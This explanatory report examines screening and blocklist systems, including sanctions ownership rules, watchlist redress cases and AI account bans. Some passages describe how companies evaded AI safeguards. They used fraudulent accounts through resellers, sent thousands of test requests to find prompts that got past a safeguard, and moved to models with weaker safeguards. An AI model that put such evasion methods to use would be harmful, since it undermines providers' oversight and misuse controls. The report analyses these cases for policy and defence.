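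There is little published data on how often reviewers dismiss a true match. ThetaRay lists "alert fatigue" among its client's problems, but this is a vendor's description, not an error rate. Secure Flight's regular measures could not have detected the problem either, because they did not count missed matches. GAO did find that airport staff had made mistakes in acting on the system's decisions at the checkpoint. Officials at five of the nine airports it contacted reviewed such mistakes and tried to fix the causes, but TSA had no systematic way of doing this nationally.

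An organisation can test its reviewers by slipping invented true matches into their work and counting how many they catch, which also gives them something to find. The invented cases have to look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the tests rather than true matches.

### What automated review changes

Software can apply the same rule consistently across thousands of alerts. Much of this work doesn't need AI. In Huyut's test, the simple date-of-birth rule cleared about 82 percent of the false alerts without dismissing any true ones.

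Language models may clear more false matches, but Allen and Hatfield did not measure how much reviewing time their models would save. Language models are slower than older matching software, but the time saved could easily outweigh this. An extra comparison might take a model half a second and save a person half an hour of review.

Automation also makes mistakes more consistent. Tired reviewers will miss different things on different days, but a model that misreads a particular spelling will misread it every time, for every customer, at every bank that uses the model.

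Checking a random sample of cleared alerts is unlikely to expose such a fault. In the invented example, the second check clears about 9,900 false alerts and an average of 0.5 true ones. An auditor who reread 500 of the cleared alerts would have about a 2.5 percent chance of finding a mistake. Planted cases work better here too, especially if they include the kinds of names that the first check is known to handle badly.

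Many organisations will use software to clear the easy alerts and leave the rest to people. A much larger share of the alerts that reviewers see will then be true matches, which should make reviewers less likely to clear alerts out of habit. In the invented example, about one in 12 alerts they see would be a true match, instead of one in 1,000. But reviewers never see the alerts the software has cleared, so they cannot catch any true matches it cleared by mistake.

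AI companies' filters often run without human review because users are waiting for a response. The company can still make a false match less disruptive, as Anthropic does by passing blocked requests to a weaker model.

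## Evasion and the secrecy of lists

Even a careful reviewer sees only the inputs that trigger an alert, and people who expect screening may try to avoid triggering one. Governments and companies have described people acting through another person or company, changing the details that the software compares, and going to a supplier that does not screen.

A detail can change without any intent to deceive. In the Bank of Scotland case, the unfamiliar spelling came from a UK passport, but the software still missed it. DNA screening detected AI-redesigned sequences less often until developers updated their tools, and Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, warn that many current screening protocols may need further patches.

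Better matching can catch an altered name, but it cannot connect a listed company to a new one with an entirely different name. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the Entity List, said in a Federal Register (2025) notice that listed companies could create new foreign companies to get round the restrictions. BIS said it had often had to publish further rules to list affiliates one at a time. Regulators have therefore extended some lists to cover whatever a listed party owns.

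### The Treasury's 50 Percent Rule

OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) tells Americans to treat a company as blocked if blocked persons own at least half of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company is not on the SDN List. The original 2008 rule covered only companies in which a single blocked person owned at least half. The 2014 version adds together the stakes of all blocked owners, according to JD Supra.

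The calculation can be surprising when ownership has two tiers. Suppose Antun Velik, the listed man in the invented payment example, owns 50 percent of a holding company, which owns 30 percent of a timber exporter. Another listed person owns 20 percent of the exporter. Neither company is on the list.

1. Velik owns half of the holding company, so the holding company is itself a blocked person.
2. The holding company's whole 30 percent stake in the exporter therefore counts.
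3. The other listed person's 20 percent brings the total to 50 percent, so the exporter is blocked too.

A bank that multiplied the percentages would put Velik's share of the exporter at only 15 percent and the total at 35 percent, and would wrongly release the exporter's money. Under the 2008 version, the exporter would not have been blocked, because no single blocked owner held half of it.

If Velik owned 49 percent of the holding company, neither company would be blocked automatically. The holding company's stake would no longer count, leaving only the other person's 20 percent. OFAC advises caution in such cases because it may later list a company in which blocked persons hold a large minority stake or which they control by other means.

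A bank that searched the SDN List for the exporter's name would find nothing. It would need to know who owned both companies, and their ownership could change while the list stayed the same.

### The Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule

Until September 2025, the Entity List's restrictions covered a listed company's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries, unless BIS listed those too. The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September, applied the Treasury's 50 percent test to the Entity List, the Military End User List and some parties on the SDN List. If a company had several listed owners, the strictest of their licence requirements applied to it.

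BIS left out the Unverified List because officials may be able to check a subsidiary even if they could not check its parent. Ownership is a reasonable sign that a parent could obtain a subsidiary's technology, but a much weaker sign of whether officials could check the subsidiary.

BIS acknowledged that, under the rule, the government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines several lists, would no longer include every company under Entity List restrictions. Exporters had an "affirmative duty" to find out who owned the other parties to a sale, and BIS could penalise them even for unintentional violations. An exporter that knew a listed company owned part of a customer, but not how much, had to find out, apply for a licence or find an applicable exemption. A significant minority stake or shared board members also called for further checks.

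BIS argued that exporters should already be investigating ownership to comply with the Treasury's rule. It accepted that this would take longer than a name search, especially for privately held companies.

Lowe thinks the rule's main strength is that it can keep up when a listed company forms new businesses, because exporters can ask their customers for information that BIS has not published. But exporters lose a precise list of whom to avoid. Asking is also least reliable when the customer is hiding its owner, so a small exporter may have to pay for corporate data to check the answer.

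The rule was in force for only six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*). The rule never took full effect, because a temporary licence covering some transactions with the newly restricted companies had more than two weeks left when the suspension began.

BIS estimated in the notice of suspension, also in the Federal Register (2025), that it would receive 245 fewer licence applications over the year. That number does not show how many sales the rule would have affected, since some exporters would drop a customer rather than apply for a licence. In November 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room*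 (2026) links the extension to the continuing truce.

BIS did not argue in either notice that the rule had failed or that evasion had become less common. For now, it can still add individual subsidiaries to the Entity List, as it did before. The Treasury's own 50 Percent Rule remains in force.

### Ownership rules for AI models and chips

Anthropic's September 2025 restriction on companies controlled from China and other unsupported regions resembles the Treasury's rule, but its threshold is "more than 50%" instead of 50 percent or more. A joint venture owned equally by a Chinese and a German company would not exceed that threshold, although Anthropic could still exclude it if the ownership structure gave the Chinese company control.

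Other AI companies may not apply the same restriction. In July 2026, OpenAI and Google confirmed they provided AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), a Taiwanese article citing the Financial Times. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H List, but US export controls did not prohibit the sales. OpenAI said it banned direct access from China but allowed some companies with Chinese ownership to use its services in countries it supports. A subsidiary that Anthropic refuses may therefore be able to buy from a competitor without hiding its ownership.

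In November 2026, the US government applied an ownership test to the computing power used for AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round export restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to a covered company. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore covered, as its parent is.

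| Rule | What brings an unlisted company under it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury's 50 Percent Rule | Blocked persons together own 50 percent or more | In force |
| Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule | Companies on certain lists together own 50 percent or more | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Anthropic's restriction | Companies from unsupported regions own more than 50 percent, or the ownership structure gives them control | In force |
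| Commerce Department's remote access rule | The company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a specified country | In force since 19 November 2026 |

### Fraudulent accounts at Anthropic

An ownership rule cannot help if the AI company does not know who its customer is. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, more than 13 million of them by MiniMax. The companies wanted the answers for distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic does not allow competitors to do it with Claude.

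The companies gained access through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the AI companies' requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

The total averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach, and many of the requests looked harmless. Anthropic recognised the campaigns by comparing accounts and finding the same kinds of request repeated thousands of times, along with shared payment methods and coordinated timing. A bank's name search or a classifier that processes one conversation at a time would have missed this pattern, because no single account or request revealed it.

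Resellers also weaken checks on individual customers. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described an account used to produce a grant application for research on poxviruses. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so verifying the account holder's identity would, at best, have identified the reseller.

According to Lawfare, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The periods overlap, so the totals can't be added, but the daily average rose from about 640,000 exchanges to 1.6 million. Some of this increase may reflect better detection.

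All these numbers come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing that its competitors copied its work. The US government has since made similar accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six Chinese companies, including these four, and reports that they used intermediaries and spread their activity across several providers to avoid detection at any one of them. The agencies may have relied partly on the providers' investigations, so their advisory may not independently confirm Anthropic's claims.

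When activity is spread in this way, it helps providers to share information. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. It also tries to trace groups of accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can act against them all together. It can demand identity documents when it suspects someone of reselling access.

### Why some lists are public and others are not

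The government publishes sanctions lists because it relies on banks, exporters and other businesses to enforce them. Lowe adds that naming a company in advance gives the government a stronger case for penalties against anyone who still deals with it. Publication also lets listed people object. The main disadvantage is that listed people learn they are on the list and can start looking for ways round it, but they would soon find out anyway when their accounts were frozen.

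The ownership rules have made these lists less complete. The name of the timber exporter in the example is not secret, but no one has published it as blocked. The exporter's staff may not know that the company is blocked, especially if they have never heard of the second listed owner. Under the Affiliates Rule, an unlisted subsidiary could ask BIS to modify its parent's entry, but only if it realised that the restrictions applied to it.

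The terrorist watchlist needs fewer people to enforce it, and officials rather than airlines have run the searches since Secure Flight began. The government defends the list's secrecy by arguing that suspects who knew they were listed could change their plans or identities, and that an entry could reveal an investigation or an intelligence source. This argument is most persuasive for someone who doesn't know that the government is watching, and weaker for a traveller whom an airline has already refused to carry, because the refusal reveals much of what the secrecy was meant to protect.

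In DNA screening, the lists of regulated organisms are public, and so is the code of at least one screening tool, but the industry consortium does not publish its database of regulated pathogens. A more detailed list of harmful sequences would save suppliers work, but it could help someone looking for dangerous ones, which is the main argument for restricting access to it.

AI companies also disclose only part of how they screen. Anthropic publishes the categories its cybersecurity classifiers cover, but not the trained classifiers. If the categories were secret too, a programmer whose harmless request was blocked could complain but could not show that the refusal broke the company's own rules.

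The strongest objection to a secret list is that outsiders cannot correct it. The people it names do not know what to dispute, and researchers cannot check it for mistakes. The Justice Department's inspector general could find errors in the watchlist only because the office had access to the records. Inspectors can replace some of the lost scrutiny, but they check samples and may not return for years. A person who could see their own entry would often notice a wrong birth date at once. Courts have also had to decide how far the government can rely on evidence that the listed person is not allowed to see.

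Secrecy also protects a system less if people can learn its rules by trial and error. Anthropic reported that one AI company sent more than 12,000 test requests to find out which would get past a safeguard. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Withholding the rules would not have prevented this testing, but an operator can make it harder by detecting it early and closing the accounts involved.

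### The case for strategic ambiguity

Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity non-profit, propose a more limited kind of secrecy for DNA screening. By 2030 they want more than 80 percent of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers to screen both orders and customers. They also want "strategic ambiguity", meaning that policies and disclosures should make it hard for a malicious buyer to tell which companies might let an order through.

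The two goals are connected. Suppose 80 of 100 DNA suppliers screen their orders, and a certain dangerous order would trigger an alert at any of those 80. A buyer who chose a supplier at random would have an 80 percent chance of triggering an alert on the first attempt, but one who knew which 20 suppliers did not screen could get the DNA without triggering any.

But the 80 percent is only the chance of a warning. A buyer whose order was refused could still try another supplier. Ambiguity therefore helps most when suppliers report suspicious orders and someone follows them up quickly, which is why Monrad and colleagues also want better ways to pass signs of misuse to law enforcement.

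The November 2026 US policy will make this ambiguity harder to preserve. Researchers with federal funding must buy from approved suppliers, so the government has to publish a list of them. A supplier missing from the list may still screen its orders, but the list will narrow down which suppliers might not.

Ambiguity can also protect careless suppliers. If nobody outside the industry knows which companies fail to screen, customers cannot avoid them and legislators cannot easily judge whether voluntary screening is working. A regulator could collect the results in confidence and publish only the share of companies that screen. This would preserve most of the ambiguity and still show whether the industry had reached 80 percent, but it would put less pressure on individual companies than publishing their names.

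The objection that secret lists are hard to correct applies only partly here. Scientists could still examine a published standard and point out mistakes, because hiding which suppliers screen does not require hiding what they screen for. Hiding which suppliers screen is therefore easier to defend than hiding the list of sequences, as long as a regulator can see which companies are failing.

### Deterrence and displacement

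Screening can deter people from trying to misuse a product, or it can push them to another supplier. Either way, the original supplier sees fewer suspicious requests and has no record of people who gave up without trying, so it cannot tell from its own records which has happened.

Anthropic's September report contains the most direct evidence of displacement. When the company banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. MiniMax set up a shell company, with no obvious link to itself, to resell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic concluded that MiniMax did this to collect users' exchanges with the models for training.

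Another Chinese company, Zhipu, tried to draw on Fable's cybersecurity abilities but gave up after the safeguards protecting Fable interfered. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

These cases show that displacement happens, but not how common it is. Anthropic can describe only the campaigns it detected, and it chose unusual ones for its report. The companies involved also had large budgets and a strong commercial motive. Someone working alone might give up after a refusal that would only briefly delay a large AI company.

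The evidence on the older lists is no better. BIS had to keep publishing rules, which suggests that some listed companies moved business to affiliates, but it gave no count of how many did so or how many stopped trying to buy American technology. Comparing sales before and after the Affiliates Rule took effect might have been useful, but the rule was in force for only six weeks, with a temporary licence in place, which was too short for a fair test.

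For DNA, the 80 percent target rests on the reasonable assumption that a malicious buyer would look for a supplier that does not screen. Mehta and Hopkins point out that the United States has limited jurisdiction over suppliers abroad, so such a buyer could still order from a foreign supplier if screening were required domestically. No one knows how often refused customers do this. Suppliers could start to find out by confidentially comparing the orders they refuse, but this would only show whether the same customers tried other suppliers that screen.

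## Notice, appeal and removal

Someone whom a screening system has wrongly stopped needs five things to put the mistake right:

- *Notice.* They have to know that a list entry or an alert caused the refusal.
- *Reasons.* They need enough detail about what the operator believes to be able to dispute it.
- *A chance to answer.* Somebody has to read the evidence they send.
- *An independent decision.* The person who rules on the dispute should not be the one who made the entry.
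- *Correction.* The mistake has to come out of every database that copied it.

A failure in notice, appeal or removal can make the others less effective. People who don't know why they were listed may send the wrong evidence when they appeal. Even if they win, they can still be stopped at an airport if an old copy of their entry remains.

| System | Notice | Reasons | Chance to answer | Who decides | Correction |
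|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Fly List (US persons) | After a refused boarding and an inquiry | A summary, where the government thinks it possible | Written evidence | The head of TSA, then a court | Each agency has to clean its own database |
| SDN List | Public from the first day | A press release, and sometimes more on request | Written petition | The Treasury, then a court with limited powers | OFAC publishes the removal, and banks update their copies |
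| UN list for al-Qaida and Islamic State | Public | A published summary | Petition and interview | An Ombudsperson recommends, and states can overrule | Each country lifts its own freeze |
| Claude account | When the user tries to log in, or by email | Often only the general policy | Online form | Anthropic's own staff | Anthropic restores the account |
| DNA order | When the supplier refuses | Up to the supplier | Up to the supplier | The supplier | No common procedure |

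### The travellers' redress programme

Travellers who are delayed, repeatedly searched or kept off a flight can apply to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP), which TSA runs. If a watchlist entry caused the problem, the Threat Screening Center reviews the entry with the agencies that submitted it. The applicant then gets a letter, which may include a redress number for future bookings.

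Of the roughly 20,000 inquiries that US persons sent between December 2021 and September 2023, only the 289 mentioned earlier were related to the watchlist. Many travellers had been randomly selected for a search. GAO found that, of the 268 applicants who were actually on the watchlist, the government removed 88, moved nine to a less restrictive category and left 171 where they were.

Thirty-six percent of listed applicants improved their position. But listed applicants were only about one in twenty of the US persons on the watchlist, so that figure is not an error rate for the rest.

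Most DHS TRIP applicants never learn whether they were on the watchlist. They can send evidence, but they have to guess whether the problem is a trip abroad, a relative or a stranger with the same name. Officials told GAO that freedom of information requests, letters from members of Congress and complaints to inspectors general generally neither change a person's status nor reveal it. A lawsuit can prompt a review if the plaintiff has also applied to DHS TRIP about the watchlist. The screening center gives the relevant agencies ten days to send any new information and may then remove the entry.

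The agencies that handle watchlist inquiries had no overall deadline for answering them. In March 2025, GAO recommended that they set one, and that the FBI, NCTC and other agencies each monitor how long their part takes. People who lose a security clearance or a transport worker's credential because of the watchlist can appeal to the agency that refused them. But GAO found that the screening center had no procedure for reviewing the watchlist entry when someone made such an appeal.

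### The wrong boxes on an FBI form

Rahinah Ibrahim's case shows how hard it can be to correct even a clerical error. In November 2004 Kevin Kelley, an FBI agent in San Jose, filled in a form about Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford. The form listed six databases and asked the agent to tick the ones she should *not* go into. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Ibrahim v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2019), Kelley mistakenly ticked the four he wanted her in and left the other two, including the No Fly List, blank.

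On 2 January 2005, police handcuffed Ibrahim at San Francisco airport and held her for about two hours. She was recovering from surgery and had asked for a wheelchair. An official then told her her name had come off the list. She flew to a conference in Hawaii the next day and later home to Malaysia. In March, an airline in Kuala Lumpur refused to let her board a flight back to Stanford.

By then the mistake had spread to the State Department, which had revoked her student visa on 31 January. An official there had been working through a stack of revocations with what the official called "virtually no derogatory information", and had decided that the existence of an FBI investigation was enough to revoke a visa. A colleague explained the approach in an email: "The idea is to revoke first and resolve the issues later."

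Ibrahim applied for redress in March 2005 and got a reply almost a year later. TSA wrote that it had corrected her records if a correction was warranted, but did not say whether one was. She had already sued, in January 2006. During the case, the government took her off the wider watchlist in September 2006, put her back in March 2007 and removed her again in May 2007. In October 2009 it listed her again under a secret exception to the reasonable suspicion standard.

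The government admitted only in May 2013 that the No Fly entry had been a mistake. Kelley learned of the mistake in September, when Ibrahim's lawyers questioned him under oath. At the trial in December, government lawyers conceded that Ibrahim had never been a threat to national security. Her daughter, an American citizen due to testify, missed her flight to the trial because of another government error.

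In *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (2014), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had denied Ibrahim due process. He was particularly concerned that correcting the central watchlist would not automatically remove bad data that the center had already exported to other agencies. The State Department's visa database, for instance, could have kept such data for years. He ordered the agencies to search every database they maintained, delete the 2004 designations or mark them as erroneous, and swear that they had done so. He also found TSA's letter inadequate, because it gave Ibrahim no assurance that anyone had traced the error and corrected it everywhere.

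The ruling was narrow. Alsup accepted that the government could not warn people before listing them, because this would help real terrorists, and he held that a person could claim redress only after some concrete harm, such as being refused boarding. He called Ibrahim's case an easy one because the government could admit a form-filling error without revealing an intelligence source. He did not decide what the government should tell someone it had listed on the basis of actual intelligence, but he suggested that in some cases a general summary of the allegations, or an interview covering the points of concern, might be enough.

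Ibrahim did not get back to the United States either. The later visa refusals were based on classified information, and Alsup had no power to review them, although he had read classified documents in the case. In January 2019 she was still on the wider watchlist under the secret exception. Her law firm had worked without pay, hoping to recover its fees if it won. Alsup cut its fee claim by almost 90 percent, and the Ninth Circuit did not overturn his decision until 2019. Few people in Ibrahim's position could find a firm willing to wait that long.

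### What Latif and Fikre added

In *Latif v. Holder*, 13 US citizens and permanent residents who could not fly argued that DHS TRIP gave them no real way to respond. Their case was harder than the one Alsup had decided because none of them could point to an admitted mistake like Kelley's. In June 2014, five months after Alsup's ruling, Judge Anna Brown of the federal court in Oregon ruled that the process was unconstitutional because the government had given them neither notice nor reasons. She ordered the government to devise a better process.

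Under procedures the government introduced in 2015, a US person who has been denied boarding can apply to DHS TRIP to find out whether they are on the No Fly List. They can then ask for the reasons, which the government gives "where possible", and respond with evidence. If they appeal, the TSA administrator can keep them on the list, remove or downgrade them, or send the case back to the screening center. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld these procedures in *Kashem v. Barr*, a later stage of the same litigation, even though the government had still withheld some of its reasons.

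Very few people use these procedures. Between December 2021 and September 2023, GAO counted nine US persons who asked for more information about why they were on the No Fly List. The government downgraded one, and the other eight cases were still open at the end of the period. Some of those eight may have been recent, so the figures don't show how long a typical case takes. One person appealed to the TSA administrator and lost.

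The TSA administrator did not write the entry, so the decision is more independent than a review by the nominating agency. But TSA is responsible for preventing attacks on aircraft, and an administrator who clears the wrong person would bear much of the blame. A judge has less at stake, though a ruling can take years.

The government can also try to end a lawsuit by taking the plaintiff off the list. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen from Portland, Oregon, says that FBI agents told him in Sudan that he was on the No Fly List and offered to help get him off it if he would inform on members of his mosque. He refused. He also says that the United Arab Emirates later detained him for 106 days at the FBI's request. Fikre sued while stranded in Sweden. In 2016 the government removed him from the list and asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that there was nothing left to decide.

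The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). The government had promised not to relist Fikre based on the information it then had, but this did not rule out relisting him if he did the same things again, and the government had never disclosed what those things were. The ruling let the suit continue without deciding whether his allegations were true or the original listing was lawful. It still matters for redress, because without it the government could avoid ever explaining an entry to a judge by removing anyone who looked likely to win.

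The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board proposed two further changes in January 2025, according to Just Security. The government would tell Americans that they were on the Selectee List if they had repeatedly been pulled aside for extra screening and had complained. It would also consider letting lawyers with security clearances see and challenge the classified evidence against their clients.

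The second proposal would probably help more, because a lawyer who can read the evidence may notice that it describes someone else or depends on one bad source. But clients would need to find and pay such a lawyer. Neither proposal would help people whose trouble is unrelated to travel, such as those who say banks froze their accounts because of the watchlist. They wouldn't help foreigners either, although one board member, Travis LeBlanc, wanted to extend redress to citizens of close allies.

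The board can do little to press for any of this. President Trump dismissed LeBlanc and other members, and Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes a board with one member left.

### Petitions to the Treasury

People on the SDN List start with a large advantage over those on the No Fly List because the Treasury publishes their names and usually some of its reasons for listing them. They can petition OFAC for removal by arguing that the original basis was insufficient or that circumstances have changed. They can also ask for a meeting and propose remedies, such as resigning from a company's board or selling shares. OFAC must give a written decision, but its regulations set no deadline.

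The Russian aluminium producer Rusal came off the list because its ownership changed. OFAC had sanctioned it in April 2018 because the billionaire Oleg Deripaska, who was also listed, controlled it through a parent company. Deripaska cut his stake in the parent from about 70 percent to below 45 percent and gave up control, and OFAC removed both companies in January 2019. Deripaska stayed on the list. The sanctions were meant to achieve this result, and a removal like this does not mean that the original entry was wrong.

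The number of removals is a poor guide to the number of errors. OFAC says it removes hundreds of people and organisations each year, but some have died or changed their behaviour, and it removes others for political reasons. It removed more than 500 names at once in June 2025, when President Trump ended the Syria sanctions programme.

The weak point of the petition process is that the office that made the entry also decides the petition. A petitioner who loses can sue, but the court's review is limited, and the judge may read classified parts of the file that the petitioner cannot see. Courts have set some limits on the process. In *Al Haramain v. Treasury*, which Alsup cited in Ibrahim's case, the Ninth Circuit held that OFAC had violated an Islamic charity's rights by failing to give it adequate reasons, and that OFAC should have considered providing an unclassified summary or allowing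 a lawyer with a security clearance to see the evidence. But the charity stayed on the list because the judges thought better procedures would not have changed the result.

### Kadi and the UN Ombudsperson

European courts have gone further. In October 2001 the UN Security Council added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its sanctions list for people associated with al-Qaida and the Taliban. The European Union copied the entry and froze his assets. Kadi had no hearing at the UN. The EU showed him no evidence because, in its view, it was only carrying out the Security Council's decision.

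In September 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled that the EU had to respect fundamental rights even when applying a UN list. The court annulled the freeze on Kadi's assets but left it in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The European Commission sent him a short summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply and listed him again.

Kadi sued again and won in 2010. The EU's institutions and Britain appealed, and the court ruled against them in July 2013. It held that a listing can stand only if at least one allegation is detailed enough to answer, sufficient to justify the listing, and backed by evidence if the person disputes it. If the authorities withhold evidence from the judges, the judges must decide without it. None of the allegations against Kadi met this test.

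This review is much stricter than the one OFAC faces. But the country that supplied the intelligence may be unwilling to show it to a foreign court, which could then strike down a justified entry for lack of evidence. Without such review, though, one government could freeze a person's money indefinitely on the word of another.

Kadi came off the UN list in October 2012, before the 2013 judgment, through the Ombudsperson's review process. The Security Council had created the office of the Ombudsperson in December 2009 under pressure from his case and others like it. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, talks to the petitioner and reports on whether there is currently a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect automatically unless all 15 members of the sanctions committee vote against it within 60 days,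 or one of them refers the case to the full Security Council.

By 2020 the process had removed more than 50 people and more than 20 organisations, and roughly two-thirds of the petitions that reached a decision had succeeded. In the process's first decade, the committee never overruled a recommendation to remove someone. These results suggest the office had influence. They don't show that two-thirds of all listings were wrong, because people with weak cases may not have petitioned and some petitioners had cut their ties with al-Qaida since the UN listed them.

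The UN Ombudsperson's office covers only the list for al-Qaida and Islamic State, so people under the UN's other sanctions have no Ombudsperson. Governments can refuse to share classified evidence with the office. The post was vacant for almost a year from August 2017, which delayed cases.

### Banned accounts at Anthropic

AI companies ban far more accounts than there are people on government lists. Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, August 2025) and 1.45 million in late 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). For the first half of 2026 it reported 11.4 million bans, nearly eight times the late 2025 figure (Anthropic, July 2026).

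| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

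Anthropic has not explained the jump. In its two 2025 reports, it described bans for breaking its usage policy, while in the 2026 reports it also mentioned its terms of service and its rules on unsupported regions. This wider description may explain some of the rise in late 2025, but the description did not change between the last two periods. Anthropic attributed campaigns involving tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to Chinese AI companies, but those accounts would make up less than 1 percent of the 2026 bans. Other fake or automated accounts could make up a much larger share.

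A breakdown of bans by reason would help by showing how many people lost access because of where they live, what they asked for or how they paid. Anthropic already breaks down its reports of child sexual abuse material in the same period, with 12,614 from matching known images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones.

A user banned by Anthropic can appeal by logging in and filling out a form, which goes to the company's Safeguards team. Anthropic warns that replies are slower than usual. Banned users can delete their accounts and generally export their data, though Anthropic may limit what they can download, depending on the violation. If Anthropic pauses a whole organisation because of unusual activity, members whose own accounts are in good standing can ask for a review.

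The process therefore offers notice and a chance to respond, but the company that imposed the ban also decides the appeal. That is normal for a private service, and most users can switch to a competitor, while a person on the No Fly List cannot. This arrangement is a bigger problem for someone whose business depends on the company's model.

### Why successful appeals do not measure wrongful bans

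The last column of the table shows the share of appeals against Anthropic's bans that succeeded, which was about 3 percent in late 2025 and 11 percent in early 2026. That share depends heavily on who appeals, so it doesn't measure how many of all bans were wrong.

Suppose two companies each ban 1,000 accounts, 100 of them wrongly. At both companies, 30 of the wrongly banned users appeal and 20 get their accounts back. At the first company, ten users who deserved their bans also appeal, so 20 of 40 appeals succeed, or 50 percent. At the second, spammers also send 370 automated appeals, so 20 of 400 succeed, or 5 percent. The success rates differ tenfold even though 10 percent of the bans at each company were wrong.

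The share also depends on the reviewers, since a careless team that rejects nearly every appeal will seem to make very few mistakes. And a company can reverse a ban that was correct under its rules, perhaps because the user has promised to stop or the rules have changed.

If every reversal corrected a mistake, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in the first half of 2026, or 0.37 percent of all the accounts it banned. These figures don't provide a useful upper limit, because there is no good reason to assume that users who never appealed were wrongly banned as often as those who did. That assumption would put the number at about 1.2 million. The true number could be lower because owners of throwaway accounts rarely appeal, or higher because some honest users give up and some valid appeals fail.

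The success rate of appeals tripled in 2026, which is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, or its reviewers may have become better at recognising mistakes. To find out, it could have people who did not make the original decisions examine a random sample of bans, including ones that nobody appealed.

Figures from other companies have the same problem, and many count different things. OpenAI publishes case studies of accounts it has banned for misuse, but these cannot show how often it bans the wrong people. Video platforms have longer records. In the spring of 2020, with many of its human reviewers at home, YouTube relied more on software and accepted that it would take down more harmless videos. It removed about 11.4 million videos in total over three months. Users appealed about 325,000 of the removals, and YouTube restored about 161,000 videos, or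 half of those appealed. In the previous three months, it had restored about one in four appealed videos.

The success rate of appeals at YouTube probably did rise because the company made more mistakes, since it had said in advance that it would. But users appealed only about 3 percent of removals, so even here the figures can indicate only that wrong decisions increased, not how many there were.

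### What EU platform law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms several rights that banned users elsewhere lack. A platform that suspends an account over something the user posted must explain the facts and the rule it relied on, and disclose whether it used automation. Users have at least six months to complain, free of charge, and the platform cannot leave the decision entirely to software. Users can then take the dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. The platform must engage with that body in good faith, but the body's decision is not binding.

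These rules were written for services that store what users post and show it to the public, and they do not fit private conversations with an AI model well. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only "some aspects" of Claude.ai, which its overview does not name, and the company notes that the official reporting templates do not always suit its kind of service. A European who loses an account over something said in a private chat may therefore have no right to an outside review under the Digital Services Act.

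### Claude users with Russian passports

In October 2026, Russian passport holders living outside Russia reported on Reddit, X and Telegram that they had lost their Claude accounts right after an identity check. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) collected the complaints. One man said he lived in New Zealand, where Claude is available, on a four-year visa. He said Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days before it asked for his passport and blocked him. Users in Georgia and Armenia described similar experiences. The bans reportedly affected people who had no residence permit for the country they lived in.

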